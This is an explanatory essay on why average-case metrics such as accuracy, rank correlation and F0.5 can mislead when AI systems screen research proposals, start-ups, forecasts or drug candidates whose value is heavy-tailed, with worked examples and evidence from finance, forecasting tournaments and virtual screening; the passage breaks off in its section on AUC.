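# Why average-case metrics mislead when AI makes research decisions with heavy-tailed value

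## Heavy-tailed value and the usual ways of scoring an AI judge

Research organisations usually have more candidates, such as grant applications, possible experiments or reported software flaws, than they can pursue. Some now hand part of the choice to an AI system, typically a large language model that reads each candidate and returns a score, a rank or a verdict. This output is a proxy for the candidate's value, which nobody knows yet. Before relying on such a judge, an organisation usually tests it with an average-case metric, which gives every test case equal weight. Equal weighting does little harm when the cases matter about equally, but it can mislead badly when a few projects produce most of the value, because a judge can then be right about nearly every case and still lose most of that value.

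People delegate to AI to different degrees. A system that screens rejects the weakest candidates and leaves the rest to people. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Spanish funder La Caixa does this, with a quick human review to catch mistakes. Times Higher Education reported that CRANE, a British research network, let AI reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person had read them (*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). After academics protested, the network promised to run the review again (*Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026). A system that ranks puts the candidates in order, and people decide where to set the cutoff. A system that chooses decides what happens next. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) come close to this by using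 a model that predicts a paper's impact to steer the generation of new research ideas.

Evaluators use averages partly because they have nothing better. Thelwall and colleagues point out that there is no list of correct scores for grant proposals and that experts often disagree sharply. So evaluators measure how closely the AI agrees with people. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees government research funding in Britain, plans a trial that will compare what an AI system would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. Another reason is convenience. *SciImpact* (2026), a benchmark for predicting scientific impact, reduces every question to a choice between two works because its measures of impact come on different scales. One of its stated limitations is that such choices do not test ranking over a large pool, which a funder with hundreds of applications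 needs.

Six metrics come up again and again. In the definitions below, a hit is a candidate that really does belong at the top.

- Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no calls that the judge gets right.
- Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the experts or the outcomes do.
- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the reference score.
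- Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same candidates match, from −1 for an exact reversal to 1 for the same order.
- Recall is the share of all hits that the judge finds.
- Precision is the share of the judge's flagged cases that are hits.

Raw agreement overstates a judge's reliability when most cases are negatives. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), two AI judges gave the same verdict on 95.0% of the candidate matches for one model's forecasts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.54. The two figures imply chance agreement of about 89%. For another model's forecasts, raw agreement was lower (89.4%) but kappa was higher (0.59).

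Which judge looks better can also depend on the metric. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, had human reviewers and four AI models score 70 one-page proposals by student teams on 20 research questions, and compared each judge with the human panel's average. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a mean absolute error of 0.48 points on a five-point scale, against 0.57 for an individual human reviewer. But it picked the panel's favourite on 55% of the questions, compared with 70% for the humans. Another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, had an error of 0.58, close to the human figure, but its rankings bore almost no relation to the panel's (Spearman 0.07). A judge can keep its error low by giving every proposal roughly the usual mark. The sample is small, however, so the gap between 55% and 70% is only three questions, and the panel average includes each reviewer's own marks,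 which helps the humans.

Thelwall and colleagues dropped accuracy and absolute error and used only Spearman correlation, because funders act on the order of proposals and can correct afterwards for language models giving higher marks than experts do. That is a sensible choice, but Spearman correlation still gives the order of the 700th and 800th proposals as much weight as the order of the 1st and 101st.

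### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values are common enough that a few cases make up much of the total. The standard model is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe wealth. It has a smallest possible value m and a positive exponent α, the tail index. The chance that a case is worth more than x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for any x of at least m.

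With α = 2, doubling the threshold cuts the number of cases above it to a quarter. With α = 1.16, about 45% remain, so very large values stay fairly common.

The share of the total that sits in the top fraction p of cases follows quickly. Those cases begin at the value m × p^(−1/α), because a fraction p of cases exceeds that value. The part of a Pareto distribution above any threshold is again Pareto with the same α, so the average of the top cases is p^(−1/α) times the overall average. Multiplying by their number gives their share:

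top share = p × p^(−1/α) = p^(1 − 1/α).

The formula needs α above 1 because the mean is otherwise infinite. With α = 1.16, the top 20% of cases hold about 80% of the total (the 80/20 rule), and the top 1% hold about 53%. With α = 2, the top 1% hold 10%. By contrast, in a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top 1% hold 1.4% of the total and the top 20% hold 24%.

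Many real quantities look lognormal instead, meaning their logarithm is normally distributed. This tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. Every lognormal distribution is mathematically heavy-tailed, but the tail can be too slight to matter in practice. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How much does performance differ between people* simulated several lognormal distributions. The top 1% held 9.5% of the total when the logarithm had a variance of 1, but only 2.2% when the variance was 0.1. The commenter advised asking what share the top 1% holds rather than treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property.

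### A worked example

A funder receives 1,000 proposals. Ten are worth 1,000 units each and the other 990 are worth 1 unit each. The funder has money for 100 grants, so a perfect judge would select proposals worth 10 × 1,000 + 90 × 1 = 10,090 units.

Assistant A flags two of the ten great proposals and nothing else. It misses the other eight, so its accuracy across all 1,000 proposals is 99.2%. The funder pays for the two flagged proposals and picks the other 98 grants at random from the remaining 998, which are worth about 9 units each on average. The expected total is 2,000 + 883 = 2,883 units.

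Assistant B flags nine of the ten, along with 91 ordinary proposals. It makes 92 mistakes, so its accuracy is 90.8%. The funder pays for everything B flagged and collects 9,000 + 91 = 9,091 units. B is wrong more than ten times as often as A but captures more than three times the value. An assistant that flagged nothing would be 99.0% accurate, but the funder would have to choose proposals at random and would collect 1,099 units on average.

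Accuracy misleads here because it counts a missed hit and a false alarm as one mistake each. A missed hit loses 999 units of value, the difference between a great grant and the ordinary one that takes its place. A false alarm loses nothing as long as there are places left over, because an ordinary proposal would have filled the place anyway. Recall correctly favors B (90%, against 20% for A), but precision favors A (100%, against 9% for B).

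The size of the budget also matters. With money for only ten grants, the funder would have to pick ten of B's hundred flagged proposals at random, and would collect about 909 units. Using A, it would fund the two flagged proposals and eight random ones, and collect about 2,072. B does better under the original budget, despite its lower accuracy, because that budget is large enough to cover its false alarms.

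How much A loses also depends on how heavy the tail is. In the table, both assistants make the same calls as before, with accuracies of 99.2% and 90.8%, and only the value of each of the ten great proposals changes.

| Worth of each great proposal | Share of all value in the top 1% | A's take, as a share of the best possible | B's take, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 29% | 90% |
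| 100 | 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 10 | 9% | 66% | 95% |
| 2 | 2% | 93% | 99% |

The second row is about as concentrated as a Pareto distribution with α = 1.16, and the third about as concentrated as one with α = 2. In the last row, the choice between A and B hardly matters.

Metrics for rankings and scores can fail in the same way. Suppose the 990 ordinary proposals differ from one another by tiny amounts, so that every pair has a correct order. A judge that orders all 990 perfectly but puts the ten great proposals last agrees with the true order on 98.0% of pairs and has a Spearman correlation of 0.94. It funds 100 ordinary proposals and collects about 100 units, a tenth of what a lottery would collect on average. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* described a more realistic case, a forecaster who is very good on the bottom 90% and pulls every prediction toward the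 typical outcome. A lottery might beat that forecaster because its expected return is the mean, which is far above the median when the tail is heavy.

Mean absolute error accounts for the size of each mistake, but it can still rank a worse judge above a better one. A judge that scores every proposal at 1 has an average error of 9.99 units and is no better than chance at picking winners. A judge that scores the ten great proposals correctly and all the others at 12 has a higher average error, 10.89, but choosing proposals by its scores loses no value because the great ones still rank first.

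### Value before and after the fact

The example assumes that a good enough judge could see what a proposal is worth, but often nobody could. The ex post value of a choice is what it turned out to be worth. Its ex ante value is what one could reasonably have expected beforehand, which is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) illustrates the difference with a lottery in which a thousand people buy tickets and one wins. Afterward, the winning ticket is worth the prize and the others are worth nothing, but beforehand every ticket was worth the same.

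Suppose that, on the available evidence, the ten great proposals look exactly like 490 of the ordinary ones. Each of those 500 then has an ex ante value of (10 × 1,000 + 490 × 1)/500, or about 21 units, so the best possible judge funds 100 of them and expects 2,098 units. The top 1% of proposals ranked by ex post value still hold 91% of the total, while the top 1% ranked by ex ante value hold only 2%. Grading this judge against 10,090 units would penalize it for missing almost 8,000 that no judge could have expected to capture. A judge could collect 9,091 units only through luck or prior knowledge of the outcomes.

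Thelwall and colleagues similarly argue that judging grant-funded projects by their results is unfair to reasonable ideas that failed for reasons outside the researchers' control, such as a vaccine abandoned because of unexpected side effects. A judge can fairly be scored only on the part of a project's value that was foreseeable, so it matters how large that part is.

A paper's later citations are clearly predictable to some extent. Li and Jacobson trained a model that used only a paper's title, abstract and date, and its predictions of five-year citation counts for papers from 2021 had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with the actual counts. That figure probably overstates how useful the predictions would be to a funder, since they did not adjust for field and papers in some fields are cited more than in others. It is also weak evidence of how well the model predicts the most highly cited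 papers, because they trained it on the logarithm of citations, so the step from 10 to 100 counts about as much as the step from 100 to 1,000. Tests on famous older work have a further problem, which *SciImpact* lists among its own limitations. A language model may have seen prize-winning or highly cited papers in training, and recognising them is much easier than forecasting.

People also have some ability to predict success. Canada's Inventors Assistance Program rates inventions for a small fee, and many inventors persist despite bad ratings, so the ratings can be checked against outcomes. According to a commenter on *How much does performance differ between people*, 55% of the inventions with the highest rating succeeded commercially, and none of those with the lowest did. But these figures count success only as yes or no, so we can't tell from them whether the raters could distinguish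 a modest success from an enormous one, which is the distinction that matters most when value is heavy-tailed.

### How heavy is the tail of research value?

Unlike shares or start-ups, research has no market price, so the best-documented stand-in for its value is the citation count. Researchers do not seriously dispute that citations have a heavy tail. *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions* (2012) traces the finding to Derek de Solla Price, who explained it by cumulative advantage, in which papers that already have citations attract more.

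Researchers still disagree about the exact curve. *Distributions for cited articles from individual subjects and years* (2015) found that, within one subject and year, a lognormal or a power law with a bend in it fits better than a pure power law. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) argues that a lognormal describes the whole distribution, including the top 1%. *Runaway Events* found that neither curve fits the most extreme papers, and that the distribution was still changing 25 years after publication.

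For grading a judge, the thickness of the tail matters more than which distribution fits the data, and newer studies of citations mostly find thinner tails. *Power laws in citation distributions* (2014) reports that older studies put the power-law exponent between 2 and 3, while larger recent ones mostly find values above 3.5. These exponents describe the density, so the tail index α is one less. With an index above 2.5, the top 1% of papers covered by the power law hold at most about 6% of those papers' citations. With an index between 1 and 2, they would hold at least 10%.

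Citations may not track value. Some commenters on *How much does performance differ between people* compared citations to a winner-takes-most market, because everyone cites the same paper even if the next best is nearly as good. If they are right, citations have a heavier tail than quality does, and a funder who missed the famous paper but backed its close rival lost much less than we would infer from citation counts.

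Estimates of cost-effectiveness come closer to measuring value, though they mostly cover health and social programmes. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, collected the datasets it could find. In the best-known one, which covers 107 health interventions in poorer countries, the median intervention prevented 5 years of illness per 1,000 dollars, the mean was 23, and the top 2.5% averaged 250. Across the larger datasets, the top 2.5% averaged roughly 8 to 20 times the mean. If every intervention received equal spending, that top group would produce 20 to 50% of the benefit. *Charity cost effectiveness really does follow a power law* argues that a later edition of the same health data follows a Pareto distribution. *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance* finds that the cost-effectiveness of education, health and climate measures is also distributed close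 to a power law, but cannot rule out a lognormal.

Sceptics doubt that the differences are so large. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *Effectiveness* (2015), pointed out that Eva Vivalt's data on development programmes showed estimated effects close to a normal distribution. 80,000 Hours replies to a similar objection, based on a database called AidGrade, that effect sizes treat curing 20% of people of a cold as equal to curing 20% of people of cancer, and ignore costs, which can differ by orders of magnitude. This shows that effect sizes cannot settle the question. 80,000 Hours expects that the same programmes would show a heavy tail if someone valued the outcomes and divided by cost, but it has not done the calculation.

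Error in the estimates is a more serious problem. The top estimate on a noisy list is probably too high. In the old health data, insecticide-treated bednets prevented 90 years of illness per 1,000 dollars. A 2022 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell works out at about 6, 15 times lower, though part of the drop is because others have since used up good opportunities. Small errors do not seem to create the heavy tail. *Charity cost effectiveness really does follow a power law* simulated errors of 20% and found that the fitted α came out slightly too high, which makes a tail look thinner than it is. That simulation does not show what errors as large as those in the bednet estimate would do.

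Allowing for all this, 80,000 Hours guesses that the best 2.5% of measurable interventions are 3 to 10 times better than the mean when judged in advance. The datasets mostly leave out research and lobbying, which are hard to measure, and 80,000 Hours estimates, largely on impression, that including them might widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10. Without that extra factor, and assuming a Pareto distribution, about 4 to 18% of the foreseeable value would be in the top 1%. That range lies around the third row of the table, where the assistant with 99.2% accuracy missed a third of the value it could have captured.

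## Evidence from finance that forecast accuracy and profit differ

A short identity shows how much an accurate judge loses when its few errors fall on the decisions that matter most. A decision's stake is the value that a wrong call would lose. Count the error as 1 if the judge gets the decision wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The loss on each decision is its stake times its error, and the average over all decisions is

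mean loss = mean stake × error rate + covariance of stake and error.

The covariance between errors and stakes is positive when errors fall mostly on high-stake decisions, negative when they fall mostly on low-stake ones, and zero when errors and stakes are unrelated. Accuracy measures only the error rate. The mean stake is the same for every judge of the same cases, so ranking two judges by accuracy can be wrong only if their covariances differ.

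In the example of the 1,000 proposals, suppose that misjudging one of the ten great ones loses 1,000 units and misjudging an ordinary one loses 1, which might represent the time people spend on a false alarm. The mean stake per proposal is then 10.99 units.

| | Error rate | Mean stake × error rate | Covariance | Mean loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.8% | 0.09 | 7.91 | 8.00 |
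| Assistant B | 9.2% | 1.01 | 0.08 | 1.09 |

A loses about 90 times what its error rate predicts, because it misjudges 80% of the great proposals and none of the ordinary ones. B misjudges 10% of the great proposals and 9.2% of the ordinary ones. Those rates are nearly equal, so its covariance is close to zero and its error rate predicts its losses well.

The tail of the stakes limits how large the covariance can get. A judge with error rate e loses the most when its errors fall on the largest stakes. If the stakes follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, it then loses a share e^(1 − 1/α) of the total, which is the share held by the top fraction e of stakes. A judge that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore lose up to 39% of the total if α = 1.16, and up to 3% if α = 2.

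### Why errors may gather where the stakes are high

That worst case would be very unlikely if errors fell at random, but Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a reason to expect a pattern. In the model, all possible tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answer at points scattered along it. Between two known points the AI interpolates, and its average squared error is proportional to the length of the gap.

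Gans compares this to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span they are standing on is 6.8 metres. If the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap. A benchmark with one question per gap would therefore show only half the error that users encounter.

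This doubling follows from the identity above, with the number of tasks in a gap in place of the stake. Longer gaps contain more tasks and produce larger errors, so the two quantities covary. For randomly scattered points, their covariance equals the product of their means. Improving the model by doubling the density of known points halves the average error, but users still encounter twice the error measured on the benchmark.

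Gans gives every task the same stake, so the model does not show that errors are more common on important decisions. That would be true only if the valuable cases tended to lie in the long gaps in the training data. This is plausible for research, since a great proposal may be unlike anything the AI was trained on, though human reviewers may also struggle with novelty. But developers can counter this by giving rare but important subjects more weight in training, one of the remedies Gans lists, which could make the covariance between errors and stakes small or even negative.

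So we have to estimate the size of the covariance from data. Finance has a lot of this data because researchers can measure both a forecast's error and the profit it produces.

### Forecast errors and trading profits

Companies pay for economic forecasts even though naive forecasts often do about as well on the usual error measures. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, argued that the companies were acting reasonably, because those measures are a poor guide to what a forecast earns. They found only a very weak relationship between error statistics and profits.

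Chan (2002), a thesis on interest-rate forecasts, describes how Leitch and Tanner compared the accuracy of seven forecasting systems with the profit from trading on them. The systems included a professional service, a statistical model and the assumption that rates would not change. Each predicted the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills up to nine months ahead, from January 1982 to December 1987. Leitch and Tanner then calculated what a trader would have made by following each system in the futures market under four trading rules. One rule was to sell futures when the system forecast rising rates and buy when it forecast falling rates, since these futures lose value as rates go up. Profit had no significant correlation with root-mean-squared error, which gives large misses the most weight, but it correlated strongly with getting the direction right.

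A trader can lose money by following the more accurate of two forecasts. Suppose futures prices imply a rate of 5.0%, and the rate turns out to be 5.2%. A forecast of 4.9% misses by 0.3 percentage points, but a trader who follows it bets that the rate will be below 5.0% and loses money. A trader who follows a forecast of 6.0% makes a profit, even though that forecast misses by 0.8 points.

The evidence for Leitch and Tanner's well-known result is limited. With only seven systems to compare at any one horizon, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. According to Chan, the economist Roy Batchelor later found that forecasters with smaller errors tended to earn more, except in trades made before the forecasts came out, and suggested that Leitch and Tanner had studied too few forecasts. Earlier work on currencies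 was also mixed. Chan reports that Boothe and Glassman (1987) found a no-change forecast to be the most accurate for both the Canadian dollar and the German mark. Ranking the methods by profit instead of accuracy gave quite a different order for the Canadian dollar but a similar one for the mark.

Chan's own results suggest that whether a more accurate forecast makes more money depends largely on how the trader uses it. Using data from 1986 to 1992, Chan compared the average forecast in a survey of professionals with a no-change forecast, which had the smaller error. Simple futures trades held for a month earned about 314 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade when based on the no-change forecast and 107 when based on the survey, averaged over the forecast horizons. Options positions lost money with both forecasts, and lost more with the no-change forecast, 249 basis points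 against 97. These figures exclude trading costs and cover only a few years.

Together, the studies suggest that forecast error is linked to profit in some markets but not in others, so the link cannot be assumed. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues on theoretical grounds for evaluating a forecast in terms of the decision it serves. Weather forecasters have long done this, but standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mention it.

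Scoring forecasts on direction instead of error size does not solve the problem in general, because directional accuracy is also an average. A trader who calls eleven small moves correctly and one huge move wrongly has 92% directional accuracy and may be bankrupt. This risk grows as the tail of the return distribution gets heavier, and returns on individual shares have a very heavy tail.

### Shares and start-ups

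The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder measured how much more US shareholders gained over about 90 years than they would have earned from Treasury bills. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, a summary of the study from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports that the thousand best stocks accounted for all the net gain, while the other 96% together only matched Treasury bills.

*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) extends the record to the end of 2025 and covers 29,754 stocks. The mean return from buying a stock and holding it for as long as it was listed was over 30,000%, while the median was negative. Morningstar's *Why Most Stocks Aren't Worth Owning* adds that 41% of the stocks beat Treasury bills and that only 46 produced half of the $91 trillion net gain. According to the investment company Prosper, 3.72% of firms account for all of it. The gains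 are also becoming more concentrated. Prosper reports that 30 firms produced 61% of the gains between 2017 and 2025, and Bessembinder calls this acceleration the most striking development of the past nine years (*Best investments over the last 100 years?*, W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026).

A forecaster who predicted that every stock would fail to beat Treasury bills would have been right 59% of the time. Predicting that each firm would fall outside the top 3.72% would have been right 96% of the time, but an investor who acted on those predictions would have avoided all the companies that mattered for profit.

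These figures were calculated in hindsight, though, and they overstate how much value a good forecaster could have captured. In *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market* (Morrow, 2026), Bessembinder warns that recognising the winners afterwards is very different from picking them in advance. The percentages also make the gains look more concentrated than they are, because the losses of failing firms cancel much of what moderately successful firms earned. Investors could also have easily held all 46 winners without any forecasting skill by buying the whole market.

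Abraham Othman of AngelList, an online platform for investing in start-ups, has argued that investors should back every credible early-stage deal if the tail index α of returns is below 1. The mean return is then infinite, so turning down a credible deal is always a mistake, because the most an investor can lose is the money put in. The average return per deal in a typical portfolio also keeps growing with the number of deals n, in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). With α = 0.9, an investor who makes ten times as many deals can typically expect about 29% more per deal. When α is above 1, the mean is finite. More deals bring a typical portfolio closer to that mean but do not raise the mean itself, so a skilled picker could do better by being selective.

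No start-up can be worth more than the whole economy, so the mean cannot be infinite. The argument also assumes that the investor has enough money and that founders will accept it. Within those limits, the argument favours judges like Assistant B, which let in many ordinary cases to avoid missing a great one.

The case for backing everything is stronger if investors cannot identify the best deals in advance. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, tested whether they can, using data on 26,522 start-ups and 8,249 investors. They replaced each deal in an investor's portfolio with a random one from the same year, industry and region, and repeated this 1,000 times. They measured the return on a deal as the size of the start-up's next funding round divided by the size of the current one, or zero if it raised nothing more within three years.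 Real portfolios were slightly less likely than random ones to contain only deals with zero return. But they were no more likely to reach an average return of 5 or above, and even the best investors did no better than the luckiest of an equal number of random pickers.

The test can miss some kinds of skill. Every random deal was one that some investor in the data had chosen, so the test would miss a skill that all investors share, such as turning away hopeless companies. Funding rounds are also a poor proxy for the eventual sale or stock-market listing, where the largest returns come from. Very successful portfolios are so rare that the test could miss a moderate skill at building them, and Knicker and colleagues warn against concluding that individual managers have no skill.

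Jackson and Strebulaev, in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, do find signs of skill in data on more than 100,000 people who have worked at US venture capital firms. They report that 5% of venture capitalists generated 90% of the profits, but luck alone could produce that, since a Pareto distribution with α of about 1.04 is just as concentrated. They also find that education and earlier work experience predicted who would do well, which is better evidence of skill because luck alone would not produce that pattern. However, the pattern could reflect better access to good deals as well as better judgement.

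### Language models as start-up pickers

If some of the difference between start-ups is foreseeable, an AI system might learn to predict it. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on anonymised profiles of 9,000 founders, 810 of whom had succeeded. A founder counted as successful if their company was sold or listed at a value of more than $500 million, or raised more than $500 million from investors. The profiles covered only the founder's education and career before the company began.

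VCBench ranks models by F0.5, a blend of precision P and recall R that gives precision twice the weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R).

The stated reason for this weighting is that a bad investment costs a venture capitalist more than a missed one. Othman holds the opposite view. The table gives the scores of five of the models, and its last two columns convert precision and recall into approximate numbers of founders.

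| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Founders flagged | Successes found, out of 810 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% | 450 | 131 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 20.1% | 2,780 | 478 |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 65 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 15.1% | 4,440 | 560 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% | 40 | 24 |

GPT-4o ranked first of the nine models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked eighth despite finding four times as many successes. Which of them would make an investor more money depends on how much a success returns. Suppose the investor puts the same amount into every founder a model flags and loses all of it on the failures. The investor would then earn more in total with Gemini 2.5 Flash if the average success returned more than about 9 times the investment. In reality, only about 1.9% of founders succeed by this definition, compared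 with 9% in VCBench. If the models kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, the threshold would rise to about 43 times. That return is high but possible, since an early stake in a company valued at 10 million dollars grows fiftyfold if the company reaches 500 million and issues no new shares. But the investor would need about ten times as much money to follow Gemini 2.5 Flash, so GPT-4o could still be the better choice for a small fund.

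F0.5 does not measure the size of a success. A company sold for $501 million counts the same as one worth $50 billion. Two models could have the same score even if one found only the smallest successes and the other found the same number of the largest. An investor who followed the second could earn a hundred times as much. *PHBench* (2026) uses an even earlier milestone, whether a start-up raises a Series A, which is usually its first large round of venture funding.

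It is also unclear how much the language models contributed to the VCBench results. When the profiles included details such as the names of universities and employers, GPT-4o's precision rose from 29% to 46%, which Chen, Ternasky and colleagues suspect was mainly because it recognised some of the founders. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* reports that a random forest, a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees, reached an F0.5 of 24.6% on the public half of the data, close to GPT-4o's score. The nine models are now out of date, but a stronger model on the same test would still score no higher for distinguishing large successes from enormous ones.

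### Taleb and Tetlock on yes-or-no forecasts

Reducing an open-ended quantity to a yes-or-no event is common well beyond start-ups. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2020) argues that this is a serious mistake when the quantity has a heavy tail. He describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. The two positions are consistent. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, the prediction is right 70% of the time, and the bet earns 2.3% on average.

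Suppose a forecaster correctly estimates the probability P that losses will exceed a threshold K. The expected loss from such events is P times the average loss above K, which can be much larger than K. If losses are normally distributed, that average is close to K for high thresholds, because nearly all the losses above K are only just above it. With a Pareto tail of exponent α, the average is α/(α − 1) times K, however high the threshold. The expected loss is therefore twice K × P when α = 2 and more than seven times K × P when α = 1.16. Taleb concludes that a good record on yes-or-no forecasts need not bring good results in practice, and that under some distributions it may even be a sign of worse results.

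In a later paper, Taleb and two co-authors applied this argument to forecasting tournaments, especially those that made "superforecasters" famous. The US intelligence community had sponsored those tournaments to find people who were good at estimating the probabilities of political and economic events. Taleb and his co-authors called it a masquerade to present such tournaments as a way to assess extreme risks.

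Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments never had that purpose. The organisers chose questions that would resolve soon and that experts thought had a 10 to 90% chance of coming true, because people can show skill and learn from feedback on such questions. They graded answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the superforecasting teams' scores were 25 to 70% lower than those of the control group and competitors, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

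Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also accepted that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer. Nobody had tested superforecasters on tail risks, and nobody knew how rare an event had to be before the benefit disappeared. But they defended the need for probabilities. A government cannot prepare for every imaginable disaster, and to set priorities it must judge how likely each one is. They asked what a US president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if told that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 was 10% rather than 1%.

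Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with a more general formula. The expected loss from events above K is

K × P + (the sum of the probabilities of exceeding every higher level),

where the sum is an integral from K upward. A yes-or-no forecast supplies only P. For a Pareto tail the second term equals K × P/(α − 1), so it is larger than the first whenever α is below 2.

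Taleb and colleagues also showed that a small error in a probability can produce a large error in size. Suppose a planner wants to prepare for a disaster of the size that has a 1% chance of being exceeded. If the planner's estimate of that size really has a 2% chance of being exceeded, it is too low by a factor of 2^(1/α), where α is the tail index. That factor is 1.4 when α = 2, but 4 when α = 0.5. They estimated that α is below 1 for both pandemics and wars, which makes the expected loss infinite unless something caps it. They doubted that skill in forecasting tournaments was useful even for ordinary questions, and challenged Tetlock's group to show a practical case in which refining the chance of a conflict from 15% to 17% would change a decision.

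Taleb's central mathematical point still holds, and it applies directly to VCBench, where the threshold is $500 million and most of the money may come from outcomes far above it.

Skill at predicting P does provide information about the expected loss, although Taleb and colleagues say it provides none. By their own formula, the expected loss is proportional to P if the tail index α is above 1 and stays the same, so a forecaster who correctly raises the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10% has correctly raised the expected loss tenfold. But the tail index is often uncertain. If α is 1.5 rather than 1.16, the expected loss is 3 times K × P rather than 7.25 times. You can't tell which α is right from yes-or-no forecasts at a single threshold, however many there are, so a planner needs some knowledge of the sizes of losses as well as the probability.

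Tetlock's side has good evidence of skill on questions of middling probability (10 to 90%) but, as it admits, none yet for rare events. The argument about priorities also holds, but it is a reason to want better probabilities for rare events, and success on middling questions does not show that anyone can provide them.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

AI systems have now caught up with strong human forecasters in contests of this kind. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a competition open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). No AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports that in a separate comparison by Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question,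 a statistical tie. That comparison used questions from May to August. In spring 2025, the gap was 20 points.

Metaculus bases its points on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means giving the true outcome a probability about 22% higher than the other side did, and a lead of 0.26 points means a probability about a quarter of one percent higher. So the bots have closed nearly all of a substantial gap, on questions about the future whose answers they could not have memorised from training data.

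A logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster much more heavily than the Brier score does for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. Metaculus also asks for whole probability distributions on some numerical questions, which partly answers Taleb's objection. But the result is still an average over questions, and the points for each question do not depend on how much was at stake.

Two teams can therefore tie on points and differ greatly in usefulness. Imagine 100 questions, one of which concerns a disaster that happens. The first team gave it a 20% chance and the second gave it 2%. The second team scores 230 points less on that question, but it can make up the difference by giving the true outcome a probability only 2.4% higher than the first team did on each of the other 99. A government that listened to the first team would still have had ten times as much reason to prepare.

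The published averages are not evidence that the bots have this weakness or that the professionals lack it. To find out, someone would have to assign each question a stake before it resolved, then check whether either side's errors were larger on questions with higher stakes. For rare disasters, this would take many years of questions, because very few occur in a single summer.

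## Evidence from drug screening on scoring the top of a ranked list

Drug researchers learn whether a prediction was right much sooner than disaster forecasters do, because a laboratory can test whether a molecule works. In virtual screening, a computer model scores every molecule in a library for how likely it is to act on a protein involved in a disease, and the laboratory tests some of the top scorers. Some of these models are docking programs, which estimate how well each molecule fits into the protein's three-dimensional shape. Others learn from molecules that laboratories have already tested. Chemists call a molecule that works an "active".

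Suppliers now offer close to 100 billion molecules, according to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (2026), and researchers usually look only at the top 0.01% or 0.001% of a docking run. Even 0.001% of 100 billion is a million molecules, and laboratories test far fewer. A standard test plate holds 128 molecules, each at 11 concentrations, according to *One size does not fit all* (Wellnitz, Jain and colleagues, 2025). A model is therefore useful only if it ranks active molecules in the first few hundred places.

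### What AUC measures

The most common score for a ranking in this field is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. As a cutoff moves down the ranked list, the curve plots the share of all actives that rank above the cutoff (recall) against the share of all inactive molecules that rank above it (the false-positive rate). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active ranks above a randomly chosen inactive molecule. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 on average for a random one.

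AUC is really an average rank. Suppose a list has N molecules, n of them active, and the actives have an average rank of r. If they filled the top n places, their average rank would be (n + 1)/2, so the typical active has r − (n + 1)/2 inactive molecules above it. Dividing by the number of inactive molecules gives the share of pairs in the wrong order, and therefore

AUC = 1 − (r − (n + 1)/2)/(N − n).

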